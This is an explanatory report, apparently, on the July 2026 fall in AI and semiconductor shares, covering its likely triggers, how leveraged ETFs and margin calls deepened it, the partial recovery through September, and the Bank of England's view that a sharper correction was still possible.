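On 16 July, TSMC reported a 77% rise in net profit from a year earlier and raised its forecast for the year's revenue growth to more than 40%, according to the China.com column. It also said it would spend more on factories and equipment than previously forecast. Its shares fell 7% in one session.

ABC News said the slump followed the results and the higher spending plan. Investors might dislike such a plan because the company spends the money now and the new factories may stand partly idle if demand weakens. The extra supply could also lower prices.

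But shares in Applied Materials, one of the largest companies that equip TSMC's factories, also fell, even though TSMC's spending is income for such companies and should have lifted their shares. On the afternoon of 17 July, Applied Materials was down 4.6%, more than TSMC's own American-traded shares, which were down just over 3%. Investors either were selling chip shares indiscriminately or doubted that TSMC's customers would need the new capacity.

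The effect of TSMC's results cannot be separated from K3's. TSMC published its results on Thursday afternoon, after the Taipei stock exchange had closed, so investors there could first react on Friday, when they were also reacting to K3. TSMC makes up a large part of Taiwan's main index, so its own fall accounts for part of the index's fall of more than 6%.

The KOSPI's fall on 7 July, the day Samsung reported record earnings, is clearer evidence because it came before K3. A share can fall on good results when its price already assumes better ones. If investors expect profit to double and it rises by 77%, they learn that they paid too much. The reactions to Samsung and TSMC therefore reflect high expectations more than any bad news in the results.

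### Interest rates

Higher interest rates can lower share prices because they make distant profits worth less today. At an interest rate of 4%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now. At 5% it is worth about $61, or 9% less. Higher rates also make it more expensive to borrow for data centres, and AI companies were borrowing heavily. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) cites the Bank of England's figure of about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026 by the start of October.

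The analysts who spoke to ABC News thought expectations of a rate rise had made investors more nervous about AI spending. On 17 July, futures prices implied a 52% chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise rates in September.

Most of the news in July should have made a rate rise less likely and helped shares. A weak jobs report sharply reduced the expected chance of a rise at the start of the month, according to Constantin, but chip shares still fell 11% in two days. Data released in the week of the mid-July slide then showed that American inflation had cooled.

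The differences between companies don't fit an explanation based on interest rates either. Higher rates affect nearly every company and should most hurt those whose profits lie far in the future. Micron and SK Hynix were already making huge profits, but their shares fell much further than the S&P 500. Rates may still have contributed, since a 52% chance of a rise is enough to worry a company that needs to borrow, but there is little evidence that they set off any of July's main falls.

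### War in the Middle East

In November the Bank of England listed the conflict in the Middle East among the causes of market volatility since July. War can push up energy prices, which adds to inflation and makes central banks more likely to raise interest rates. It can also lead investors to sell risky shares. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan import most of their energy, so their markets are especially exposed to higher energy prices.

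Some of the dates fit the explanation that American strikes on Iran set off the fall. ABC News reported new strikes on 12 July, American time, and the KOSPI fell 9% on 13 July. Another wave of strikes came on 17 July, when energy was the only S&P 500 sector to rise.

An oil shock should have hurt companies that burn a lot of fuel, but American transport shares were up more than 30% for the year in mid-July. An oil shock also doesn't explain why SK Hynix fell 15.4% on 13 July, much more than the rest of the Korean market. The China.com column noted that news of a ceasefire in the Middle East had done little to lift shares. The war may have added to the selling on 13 July, but it is a poor explanation for a fall that centred on memory chips.

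Tension between America and China affects the chip trade directly. InternetUA reported that Americans were debating whether to restrict Chinese AI models on national security grounds. But such restrictions would have protected American developers from K3, so the debate is unlikely to have caused the selling.

### From chips to software

Constantin attributes the fall in AI shares on the first two days of July to a shift of money from AI infrastructure to business software. This explanation does not depend on bad news, and it fits the rise in the main American indices that week.

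The Dow's record on 2 July is weaker evidence than it looks that investors were moving from chip shares to software. A jump in Apple's shares helped lift the index, but that jump followed a Bloomberg report that Apple had told suppliers to prepare 10 million foldable iPhones, which had little to do with such a move. The explanation also fits poorly with 17 July, when nearly every sector of the American market fell, and with South Korea, where shares outside the chip industry fell heavily too.

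One possible reason for the shift to software is that software companies gain when computing gets cheaper, while the companies that sell computing lose. People later made a similar argument about K3, but investors were already acting as if they believed it two weeks before the model came out.

Another possible reason is profit-taking, or selling shares after a large rise to secure the gain. Analysts told ABC News that this was the main cause. It is consistent with which shares fell, because the memory makers had risen most. Even on 17 July, after weeks of losses, Micron was up 209% for the year and SanDisk 506%. Profit-taking doesn't explain why the selling started on 1 July and not a month earlier, but a small trigger may have been enough after the market's best quarter on record.

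### How much daily market reports can prove

Such explanations are uncertain, and two reports from 17 July gave different but plausible accounts of the day. ABC News discussed TSMC's results, profit-taking, AI spending and interest rates, but not K3, while the report that ChinaTechNews republished treated K3 as the main cause. InternetUA listed Micron among the shares under pressure that Friday, although ABC News reported it up 3.5% in the afternoon.

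Reporters have to explain a fall within hours, usually without knowing who sold or why, and on most days there is enough news to explain either a rise or a fall. Their reports are good evidence of what investors were talking about, and the dates of events can rule out causes that came too late. But neither can show how much of a fall each cause produced, which would take records of who traded, or at least prices from the minutes before and after each announcement.

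The news about Chinese chips is the most convincing trigger for the late-July fall, because it was partly a surprise and threatened many of the companies that fell most. K3 is a convincing trigger for the fall in Asia on 17 July, though TSMC's results may have contributed. Profit-taking is the best available explanation for the fall at the start of the month, mainly because the other explanations fit worse.

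None of these triggers looks large enough to have caused a 28% fall in a calm, modestly priced market. But the market was already expensive and dependent on a few AI companies. *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready* (Alencar, 2026) reports that Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was still calling the pricing of AI companies "stretched" at the end of August. The Bank had also noted in its July report that hedge funds were borrowing more. Once prices began to fall, investors who had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell them, regardless of their view of AI.

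## How did borrowed money and forced selling deepen the fall?

When investors who borrowed to buy shares are forced to sell, prices fall further, which can force other borrowers to sell. This happened in July 2026, most clearly in South Korea and at Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund. There is no reliable estimate of how much of the fall forced selling caused.

### How a loss becomes a forced sale

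Leverage means using borrowed money or derivatives to hold a position larger than one's own capital. If a fund with 100 of its own money borrows 200 and buys shares worth 300, its leverage ratio, the value of its shares divided by its own capital, is 3.

If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth 270. The fund still owes 200, so the whole loss of 30 comes out of its own money and leaves it with 70. Its leverage ratio has risen to almost 3.9, although it hasn't borrowed any more. To get back to 3, it can hold only 210 of shares, so it has to sell 60 and use the money to repay debt.

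| | At the start | After a 10% fall | After selling 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 300 | 270 | 210 |
| Debt | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| Own capital | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Leverage ratio | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The required sale equals the loss multiplied by one less than the leverage ratio, so it grows quickly with leverage. A fund with 100 of its own money and 100 borrowed would lose 20 in the same fall and have to sell only 20. A fund with no debt would not have to sell.

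A fund can let its leverage ratio rise for a while, but its lender may not allow it. Hedge funds, which are lightly restricted funds for wealthy clients and institutions, borrow mostly from prime brokers, the parts of banks that also hold their shares and process their trades. The shares serve as collateral for the loan. In the example, a one-third fall in the shares' value would wipe out the fund's capital, and the bank could lose money on any further fall.

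The bank therefore sets a minimum for the fund's own capital as a share of its holdings. If the minimum is 30%, the fund meets it at the start, when its share is 33%, but not after the fall, when its share is 26%. The bank then makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral. The fund can pay in 11 of cash or sell 37 of shares. If the bank becomes nervous and raises the minimum to 40%, the fund has to sell 95 of shares instead of 37. If the fund neither pays nor sells enough in time, the bank can usually sell the shares itself.

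### Funds that have to sell into a falling market

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund that investors buy and sell like a share. A leveraged ETF aims to multiply the daily return on an index or a single share, usually by two or three.

A double-leveraged ETF with 100 of investors' money needs 200 of exposure to the shares it tracks. If those shares fall by 10%, its exposure drops to 180 and investors' money to 80. It then needs only 160 of exposure, so it has to sell 20, normally around the close of trading. A triple-leveraged ETF would have to sell 60. After a 10% rise, the double-leveraged fund would have to buy 20. These funds therefore add to price moves in both directions, and other traders can predict their orders.

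The Bank of England estimated that leveraged share ETFs in the United States held about $200 billion. For every 1% fall, they would have to sell about $4 billion if all were double-leveraged and about $12 billion if all were triple-leveraged. Marcus Today's *The hidden danger of leveraged ETFs* quotes the Japanese bank Nomura's estimate of $9 billion, which is within that range.

In an earlier selloff, leveraged ETFs sold about $26 billion at the close on one Friday in October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with tariffs, according to a JPMorgan estimate reported in investingLive's *JPMorgan blames leveraged ETFs for worsening Wall Street selloff* (2025).

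### Crowded positions, momentum and short selling

A position is crowded when many investors hold the same shares for much the same reason. If one of them has to sell, the price falls, which reduces the value of everyone else's collateral. Margin calls can then spread between funds that have never dealt with each other.

Momentum strategies make crowding worse. They buy the shares that have recently risen most and sell them when they start to lag. By late June the biggest recent risers were mostly chip shares, which AI-focused hedge funds and leveraged ETFs also held.

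Technology momentum shares fell back during the chip rout at the fastest pace in the 27-year history of a Morgan Stanley index that tracks them, according to Webull's *The Retail Investor Gets Inevitably Wiped Out*. This shows that recent winners fell together, but not who was selling them. Tyler Neville, a podcast host and former derivatives trader quoted in the article, suggested that leveraged ETFs were responsible.

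Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, so they add to the selling when they open a position and to the buying when they close it. There is little sign that they did much to deepen the July fall. *Global Hedge Funds Rotate from AI Infrastructure to AI Monetization in July* (2026), a press release about fund positions, reports that more hedge funds bet against Apple, Meta and Nvidia that month. But Nvidia's shares rose in July, and Apple and Meta were not among the chipmakers at the centre of the fall.

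### What the Bank found before the fall

The Bank said in its July Financial Stability Report that hedge funds' prime brokerage balances for shares were at a record high, and that information from supervisors suggested they had grown by about 40% worldwide in a year. Market participants had also told the Bank that hedge funds had recently concentrated more of their positions in sectors such as semiconductors.

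The 40% figure probably overstates the increase in risk-taking. If the shares a fund holds double in value and it doubles its borrowing, its balances double but its leverage ratio stays the same. The concentration in chip shares was arguably more worrying, because a fall in those shares could hit many borrowers at once.

Leveraged ETFs were small compared with ordinary share ETFs, which held about $15 trillion in the United States. But they had grown fast, particularly those holding AI shares, and the Bank said their main owners were individual investors. It saw a parallel with the months before the summer 2024 sell-off, which leverage had made much worse.

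American investors were also borrowing heavily from their brokers. Vested Finance's *Vested Shorts* (2026) put this margin debt at $1.5 trillion, up 49% in a year, though a newsletter is a weak source for such a figure.

Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that leverage among hedge funds and ETFs in equity markets had grown over recent months. The KOSPI had fallen 9% the day before, but he did not say that forced selling was under way. At the July press conference, he also said that these markets ultimately depend on banks for their funding (Bank of England, 2026).

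### Hedge funds first sold by choice

Prime brokers can see what their hedge-fund clients buy and sell, and some share the totals with other clients. *Hedge funds dumped chip stocks for a fourth week* (Mackenzie, 2026) summarises a Goldman Sachs note, which said that in the week to 3 July hedge funds sold more technology shares than they bought for the fourth week in a row. Their selling began about two weeks before the PHLX index reached its record on 22 June, so other investors must have been buying eagerly enough to push prices up anyway.

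Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week* that hedge funds were mostly trimming shares they already owned and had opened few new bets against the sector. That looks like profit-taking, which was also the best explanation for the fall at the start of July.

But the funds still had a lot left to sell, because their net exposure to chip shares was at the 98th percentile of its recent range. Hedge funds retreated much faster in November. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reported that in five trading days they had reversed all their net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025.

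### Borrowed money in South Korea

The evidence of forced selling is stronger in South Korea, where retail investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares. *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026) reports that they put about 78 trillion won ($54 billion) into the KOSPI in May and June. Freedom 96.9's *Chip rout puts Korea’s ‘ant’ investors to the test* cites the Bank of Korea, the central bank, as saying that their leveraged investment had passed a record 60 trillion won by the end of May. That was only about 1% of the market's value, but much of it was in chip shares.

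Brokers were already selling some borrowers' shares to recover margin loans before the main fall. On 5 June, when the KOSPI fell 5.5%, they sold 166 billion won of shares this way, the most in nearly three years, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (2026). Forced sales from May to 14 July totalled 2.3 trillion won (about $1.55 billion), according to newspaper statistics reposted on the trading forum TradingQnA.

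Margin loans peaked at 38.6 trillion won on 24 June and then fell 10% to 34.7 trillion. The KOSPI fell by about a quarter between 22 June and 13 July. If borrowers' shares did roughly as badly as the index, those who still had loans were more leveraged than before, even after many had sold or repaid, and were therefore exposed to the falls at the end of the month. On 24 July, Financial News' *The Aftermath of 62 Trillion Won in Margin Investing* (2026) reported that forced sales were still rising quickly.

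Official figures on margin loans also exclude some of the borrowing. One investor told Lee and Cha they had borrowed 50 million won against an apartment to trade shares. Such a loan doesn't lead to a margin call when shares fall, but the borrower may still sell shares to repay it.

Leveraged ETFs may have mattered more than margin loans. On 27 May South Korea introduced its first ETFs offering double the daily return on a single share, either Samsung or SK Hynix. Investors put 14 trillion won into them in less than two months, according to the opinion article *The SEC should ban the products behind South Korea’s recent market meltdown* (Puckrin, 2026). Double-leveraged funds with 14 trillion won would have to sell 2.8 trillion won of exposure after a 10% fall in the share price, more than brokers' total forced sales from May to 14 July. If losses had halved their assets, the funds would still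 have to sell 1.4 trillion won in a day.

Investors could also buy such funds abroad. The largest one tracking SK Hynix had reached $16 billion in assets, according to Funds Society. A fund of that size would have to sell $3.2 billion of exposure after a 10% fall.

These calculations show what the funds would have needed to sell, which may differ from what they sold. New money into a fund makes it buy, which can offset some of the sales. The funds also often hold derivatives instead of shares, so the selling reaches the market through the banks on the other side of the contracts.

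Prices late in the day don't always fit the theory either. On 29 July the KOSPI recovered more than half of the day's loss before the close, so buying outweighed any selling by leveraged ETFs.

Borrowers were not the only large sellers. The KOSPI fell nearly 10% on 23 June after a regulator warned about leveraged ETFs, and foreign investors sold the chipmakers, according to Reuters' *KOSPI Plunges Nearly 10% After Regulator Warns on Leveraged ETFs* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 12% that day. A double-leveraged ETF tracking either company would then have had to sell exposure worth about a quarter of its investors' money.

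Reports differ on the source of the widely repeated figure of 1.2 million South Korean accounts receiving margin calls in July. Caproasia attributes it to the country's financial supervisor and adds that brokers fully liquidated 340,000 accounts, while Zacks attributes the 1.2 million to Goldman Sachs. The loan and forced-sale data are therefore safer to rely on.

Lale Akoner, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, called the rout "a textbook example of what happens when a crowded trade meets leverage". The Bank of Korea thought leverage was unlikely to endanger the financial system but warned that it could make price swings larger. On 16 July, Korean regulators announced that investors would need a cash deposit of at least 30 million won to trade single-stock leveraged ETFs, according to an article on Webull. They also temporarily stopped new listings of these funds.

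### The margin calls at Situational Awareness

The clearest case of forced selling was at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fund gained 439% in the first half of the year, according to Vested Finance. It had invested in SanDisk, whose shares rose 858% in those six months before collapsing in July.

As the shares it held fell, the fund faced "a barrage of margin calls" and began selling, according to *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026). Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, then bought most of the publicly traded shares the fund held. Semafor reported that banks had pressured the fund, and it compared the case to Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 left the lenders that were slower to act with heavy losses.

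The sale to Citadel probably limited the damage, because Citadel could hold the shares, while selling them on the open market would have pushed prices down further. The fund hurt prices through the shares it sold before the deal and through other traders' fear of what it still had to sell. Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, put the fund's forced sales at billions of dollars but did not separate the shares sold to Citadel from the rest.

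Chip shares jumped on 30 July, after the media reported the deal. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributed the rally to the removal of a forced seller. The rally is good evidence that traders thought forced selling had pushed prices too low. It isn't conclusive, because Amazon and Microsoft confirmed their huge AI spending plans the same week, which also gave investors a reason to buy.

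The losses also reached Jane Street, a large trading firm that had invested in the fund. It lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that stake and partly on Asian shares (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). By mid-August it had closed many of its losing positions and cut risk elsewhere. There is no sign that lenders forced it to, since it had still made more than $40 billion in trading revenue that year. But a firm that cuts risk after a loss can add to a fall even without a margin call.

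### How much of the fall was forced

The known forced sales look tiny next to the total losses. Situational Awareness sold a portfolio that Vested Finance valued at $16 billion, while, according to Vlastelica, the companies in the PHLX index lost $2.2 trillion of market value in July.

That comparison doesn't rule out a large effect, because a company's market value is based on the price of the latest trade. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares at $100 each. If investors sell 5 million of them and the price drops to $90, less than $500 million has changed hands, but the company's value has fallen by $10 billion. It would be better to compare forced sales with normal trading in the same shares on the same days, but the published figures aren't detailed enough.

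Data on American leveraged ETFs give a rough idea of the possible scale. Assets in leveraged chip funds fell from a June peak of $163 billion to $100 billion by 20 July, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. These figures may include broader technology funds, since otherwise chip funds would have made up about four-fifths of the $200 billion that the Bank of England counted. A double-leveraged fund would have lost roughly the same 39% from falling prices alone, so the drop doesn't show that investors were withdrawing money.

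If the whole $63 billion was a loss from falling prices, double-leveraged funds would have had to sell $63 billion of exposure to keep their leverage constant, and triple-leveraged funds twice as much. These are large amounts even for American chip shares, though the funds spread the sales over about a month. The same funds had nearly tripled in size between late March and June, and had to buy more as prices rose. Part of the July fall may therefore have reversed gains that the funds had helped to create.

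While Situational Awareness had to sell, many retail investors in America were adding to their bets. Individuals put a record $12 billion into chip ETFs, including a triple-leveraged one, in the last week of July, according to Vlastelica.

Options prices also suggest that the selling was concentrated in chips. In mid-July they implied annual volatility of 59% for a large chip ETF (Xu, 2026, *Week of 7/20/2026*), or typical daily moves of almost 4%. The gap between that figure and the S&P 500's was the widest on record, and five of the index's 11 sectors rose that week. Forced selling of crowded chip positions would produce this pattern, but so would bad news about chips alone.

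The Bank did not say in its November report how far existing weaknesses had amplified market moves. Better evidence may come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Parmar and colleagues reported in August that the SEC had sent subpoenas to large banks for information about trading by Situational Awareness. The banks' records could show what the fund sold on the open market, and on which days. An SEC inquiry does not mean that anyone broke the rules.

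## How did markets recover before the Bank's September meeting?

The wider American market recovered from the July fall within days, but chip shares had made up only about half their loss by the time the FPC met. The S&P 500 closed at a record on 4 August, four trading days after the PHLX index reached its low. On 25 September the PHLX index was about 21% above that low but still about 14% below its June record.

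### Why a 20% fall needs a 25% rise

An index that falls 20%, from 100 to 80, has to rise 25% to get back to 100, because the 20 points it lost are 25% of 80. The rise needed is the fall divided by one minus the fall, which here is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. A 3% fall needs a rise of only 3.1%, but the gap widens quickly for larger falls, and a share that has halved has to double.

Percentage gains make rebounds sound bigger than they are, because they are measured from the lower level after a fall. In early August the PHLX index was up 15% after a fall of 28% or 29%, so it had regained a little over a third of its loss.

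| Index | Fall to the July low | Rise needed | When it regained its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | 28–29% | 39–41% | not by 25 September |
| KOSPI | 39% | 64% | still 28% below at the end of July |
| Nasdaq-100 | 10% | 11% | by 22 September |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5.6% | 5.9% | 21 September |
| S&P 500 | 2.9% | 3.0% | by 4 August |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 2.5% | 2.6% | by 4 August |

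The falls for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite are measured from 16 July, so they slightly understate how far the indices were below their records. On 9 July the S&P 500 was less than 1% below its record of 2 June, according to The Star's *Nasdaq surges as chip rally offsets Iran fears* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite's record was also set on 2 June, and The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reports that the index did not beat it until 21 September. Scott (2026), in *Nasdaq 100 (QQQ) Hits All-Time High As Chipmakers Surge*, reported a new high for the Nasdaq-100 the next day.

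The Dow had fallen least in July but did not hold its recovery. It closed at 51,828.62 on 25 September, 2% below its record of 2 July and barely above its level on 29 July.

### Two rebounds in chip shares

The chip index recovered, fell back and recovered again. After jumping 8.19% on 30 July, it hardly moved on the 31st, then climbed through the first half of August. It closed at 12,399.38 on 12 August, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (2026), which put the threshold for a bull market at 12,536.99. A bull market is conventionally a rise of at least 20% from a recent low, which implies a July low of about 10,447.

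The index got there within days. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026) reported that the index opened about 5% down at 11,988.77 on 18 August, so it must have closed near 12,620 on 17 August. By the usual conventions, that close put it in a new bull market, though it was still in a correction measured from June.

The gains didn't last. The index dropped 4% in early trading on 24 August, to 11,265.94, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ, and was slightly lower on the morning of 1 September. On 14 September it lost 5.9%, after safety warnings from the leaders of large AI companies made investors worry that AI development would slow. National Business Daily's figures for the next morning imply that the index closed that day at about 11,140, 12% below its 17 August level and less than 7% above its July low.

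The second rebound was faster. Cailianshe reported that the index jumped 4.3% on 21 September and gained 6.27% over that week, its fourth weekly rise in a row and its longest run since May. It finished 25 September at about 12,680, based on Cailianshe's percentage change for the day and the opening level in National Business Daily.

That is almost where it had been on 17 August. On the morning of 15 September, ten days before the FPC met, the chip index was 24% below its record and the recovery seemed to have failed. Most people who had held chip shares since New Year still had large gains, with the index up nearly 80% for the year.

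### Which shares led and which lagged

In the first week of the rebound, the shares that had fallen furthest rose most. CFi reported on 6 August a typical gain of 8% among the fifth of S&P 500 companies that had done worst before the end of July. Shares that had held up well in July lost about 1%. Within the chip sector, the shares that had done worst rose roughly three times as much as those that had done best.

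The largest companies accounted for most of the recovery in dollar terms. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet together gained about $2.5 trillion in market value in about a week, including about $700 billion each for Microsoft and Nvidia. Dell, Arista and other suppliers of servers and networking equipment were close to or above their previous highs, but most chip shares were still 20% to 40% below theirs.

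Nvidia's shares rose in July, so they had little to recover from. National Business Daily put the company's value above $5.3 trillion on 5 August, after five days of gains, up from $4.8 trillion in late June. AMD took longer to recover. It was worth about $800 billion in mid-July and passed $1 trillion for the first time on 21 September, when its shares rose about 10%.

Other chipmakers had much further to climb. The Chinese financial news service Zhitong Finance (2026) gives their losses for July, from which the required gains follow:

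| Company | Change in July | Rise needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (American-traded shares) | −15% | 18% |
| Micron | −29% | 41% |
| Intel | −35% | 54% |
| SanDisk | nearly −50% | nearly 100% |

July was Intel's worst month since September 2000. Its shares rose 12.2% on 21 September, but that was less than a quarter of the gain they needed to recover. Micron's recovery was erratic. Its shares rose about 5% on 12 August and were down 7% in early trading on 24 August.

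By September the rally depended on a fairly small group of companies. Meta's shares gained about 13% in the week to 25 September after a strong reception for Muse, its AI assistant. Apple, which had lost 8% in the first days of August while other technology shares were rising, closed at a record on the 25th. But on 21 September, when the Nasdaq Composite set its record, 127 Nasdaq-listed shares hit new lows and only 64 hit new highs. The S&P 500 had 29 new lows and seven new highs.

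Holloway (2026), in *The Weekly Close*, described a rout in software shares, led by Gen Digital and Paychex, in the same week that chipmakers surged. At the start of July, investors had been moving money out of chipmakers and into software.

### What drove the rebound

The first rebound began in the week when the hyperscalers reported their second-quarter results. Amazon and Microsoft repeated that they would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI over the following year. Traders also learned around 30 July that Situational Awareness, the hedge fund facing margin calls, had sold most of its shares to Citadel. The timing alone doesn't show whether the spending plans or the sale prompted the rebound.

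Microsoft's shares are a better clue to why markets recovered. The end of forced selling by one fund that had bet on companies like SanDisk would lift SanDisk, but it is a poor explanation for a $700 billion gain at Microsoft, which, like other big cloud companies, had been out of favour for much of the year. Investors probably liked what the hyperscalers reported, but those companies' spending plans were not enough to keep chip shares up. The PHLX index lost 12% between mid-August and mid-September, even though none of the hyperscalers had announced plans to spend less.

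CFi attributed the start of the rebound to short sellers buying back shares, which would explain why the worst performers rose most. But Goldman Sachs had found in early July that hedge funds had opened few new bets against chip companies. Other buyers would also have produced the same pattern, such as leveraged ETFs, which have to buy after a rise.

Many individual investors saw the lower prices as an opportunity and bought around the time the rebound began. The record $12 billion they put into chip ETFs in the last week of July was a quarter of all the money that flowed into ETFs over those five days, according to Zhitong Finance, even though chip funds hold only about 1% of ETF assets. Three of the five days were before the rebound, so this money did not stop the fall by itself.

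Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks did not share their enthusiasm. Zhitong Finance quoted him as saying that a strong rebound would be no surprise, but that chip shares were unlikely to lead the next stage of the bull market. He thought the growth in chip companies' earnings was unsustainable.

Good results from smaller AI companies kept the first rebound going. The cloud company CoreWeave, the server maker Super Micro and the optical-equipment maker Lumentum reported on 11 August, and chip shares rose the next day. By then the PHLX index had made most of its August gain, so these results can't have started the rebound.

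CoreWeave's figures were also less reassuring than the market's reaction. The company raised its planned capital spending for the year from $31–35 billion to $35–39 billion, but increased its revenue forecast by much less. Its net interest bill for the quarter was $640 million, five times its adjusted operating profit of $128 million. Cailianshe quoted Dan Kemp of the consultancy Portfolio Thinking as saying that consumers and businesses were not yet spending enough to justify commitments of this size, and that some of the orders these companies boasted about might be delayed or cancelled. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thought the results showed that AI investment was spreading to more kinds of company.

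Nvidia's results are easier to rule out as a cause of the August rebound, because the rebound had already faltered by late August, when the company reports. The index was lower on the morning of 1 September than on 24 August, so the results did not restart the rebound straight away.

Interest rates may have helped shares in August. American inflation figures published on the 12th were about as mild as expected, and the S&P 500 set another record on the 13th as worries about a rate rise eased. But rates don't explain the gains in September, when the Federal Reserve raised them mid-month for the first time in three years. The yield on ten-year American government bonds reached a 19-year high of about 5.2% on the 25th. Traders then put the chance of another rise in October at 66%, up from about 50% at the start of the week, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors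 buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026). Chip shares still gained nearly 14% in those two weeks.

Falling yields helped shares on some days. On 21 September, the best day of the second rebound, the ten-year yield dropped below 5% and oil prices fell on hopes of progress in talks with Iran. Yields were back above 5% by the end of the week, but chip shares kept most of their gains.

News about AI itself is therefore the most likely reason for the September rally. Analysts thought demand for Meta's assistant could benefit companies that supply AI infrastructure, and data for August showed strong orders for capital goods. Investors had also become more confident about profits. In late September the S&P 500 traded at just under 19 times expected earnings, its lowest valuation since 2023, although its price was within 1% of a record. Earnings forecasts had risen faster than prices, largely because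 of the biggest AI companies, so shares had become cheaper if those forecasts were right.

### Did the fall spread beyond shares?

The large move in American government bonds came in September, when yields rose. Investors fleeing to safety would have bought bonds and pushed yields down. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026) linked the rise to a surprisingly strong report on the economy, which raised worries about inflation. Oil at around $100 a barrel added to those worries. The higher yields put pressure on shares and hurt the Dow more than the technology companies, so it is hard to see the rise as an after-effect of July.

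British shares had little direct exposure to AI, so the speed of the American recovery matters most for them. Any pressure that the July fall put on London through a weak American market would have been short-lived, because the S&P 500 was at a record by 4 August. The later rise in bond yields could still have hurt British companies, but it had other causes.

Companies kept raising money for AI. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, priced its first public share sale in early August, about a week after the low, and Enflame, a Chinese AI-chip designer, did the same at the end of the month. In late September SK Hynix was considering a listing for its subsidiary Solidigm, which makes storage drives, at a value of up to $150 billion. Such a high valuation suggests that SK Hynix thought investors still wanted to buy shares in memory companies.

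Borrowing is harder to judge, because the Bank's figure of about $450 billion of debt issued by AI companies in 2026 is a total up to the start of October and can't show whether lenders became more cautious after July. CoreWeave's interest bill is five times its operating profit, so it can't pay for new data centres out of its own earnings. Its decision to raise its spending plan two weeks after the low suggests that it, at least, expected to keep finding finance.

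Circular deals also continued. In the last week of September, Anthropic agreed to buy $11.6 billion of cloud services from Akamai, and Akamai gave Anthropic the right to acquire up to 5% of Akamai's shares. "It's another circular deal, so OK," Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, said in a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times. Akamai's shares rose 3.2% on the day the FPC met.

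## Why did the Bank judge that a sharper correction was still possible?

The Bank thought AI shares could fall more sharply because the main weaknesses remained after the July fall. Share prices still depended on profits that AI companies had yet to earn. Investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares, and AI companies were borrowing about three times as fast as in 2025. Government bond yields had also risen, which made problems in several markets at once more likely.

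The best support for this view is that chip shares fell by more than a quarter in July while the largest chipmakers were reporting excellent profits. Investors therefore haven't yet seen how far the shares would fall if profits disappointed.

### What the FPC said in September

The FPC met on 25 September and published its record five days later. According to *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), from the British site Financial News, the committee said that linked vulnerabilities had become more likely to crystallise since its previous meeting, in June. A vulnerability, in the Bank's language, is a weakness that would make a shock worse, such as heavy borrowing, and it crystallises when it starts to cause losses. The committee pointed to government bond yields, which had reached levels not seen since 2008 in several advanced economies.

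The FPC was also partly reassured because the financial system had coped with the higher yields and "market adjustments have been mostly gradual". That description fits the bond market and the S&P 500, which lost about 3% in the second half of July, but not chip shares or the South Korean market. The PHLX chip index lost 11% in two days at the start of July, and South Korea's KOSPI lost almost 11% in one day at the end of the month.

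Press coverage of the record led with bond yields, bank capital and AI debt rather than the July fall. This emphasis is understandable, because the FPC's job is to protect the British financial system and the S&P 500 had long since returned to record highs by late September.

July is therefore only a loose point of comparison, and the Bank has not set the PHLX index's fall of 28% to 29% as a threshold. A correction could be sharper than July's if chip shares fell further or faster, or if the rest of the market fell with them, which would matter most to the FPC.

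### The argument in outline

The Bank's reasoning is spread over several documents and interviews between June and October. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. American shares, and AI shares in particular, were still expensive after the July fall.
2. Their prices depended on AI companies earning much more in the future.
3. Hedge funds and other investors had borrowed heavily to buy shares.
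4. AI companies had borrowed heavily to pay for data centres.
5. A shock had become more likely to hit several weak points at once.

So a sharper correction than July's was possible.

Most of the Bank's argument concerns how bad a fall could be. High prices and uncertain profits give shares a long way to drop, investors' borrowing can speed up the drop, and AI companies' debt can pass the losses on to lenders. Only the point about several weaknesses giving way at the same time is directly about likelihood. The argument is therefore much stronger evidence that a severe fall could happen than that one was likely.

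### How lower earnings and a lower ratio multiply

A share's price equals the company's expected earnings per share multiplied by its forward price-earnings ratio. If analysts expect a chipmaker to earn $10 a share and investors pay 30 times that, the share costs $300. Suppose analysts then cut their forecast by 20%, to $8, and investors become less confident about growth and also cut the multiple they pay by 20%, to 24. The share price falls by 36%, to $192.

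If *e* is the fall in expected earnings and *m* is the fall in the ratio, both written as fractions, then:

fall in price = 1 − (1 − *e*) × (1 − *m*)

In the example, the combined fall is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, or 36%, compared with 20% for each fall alone and 40% if the two are simply added.

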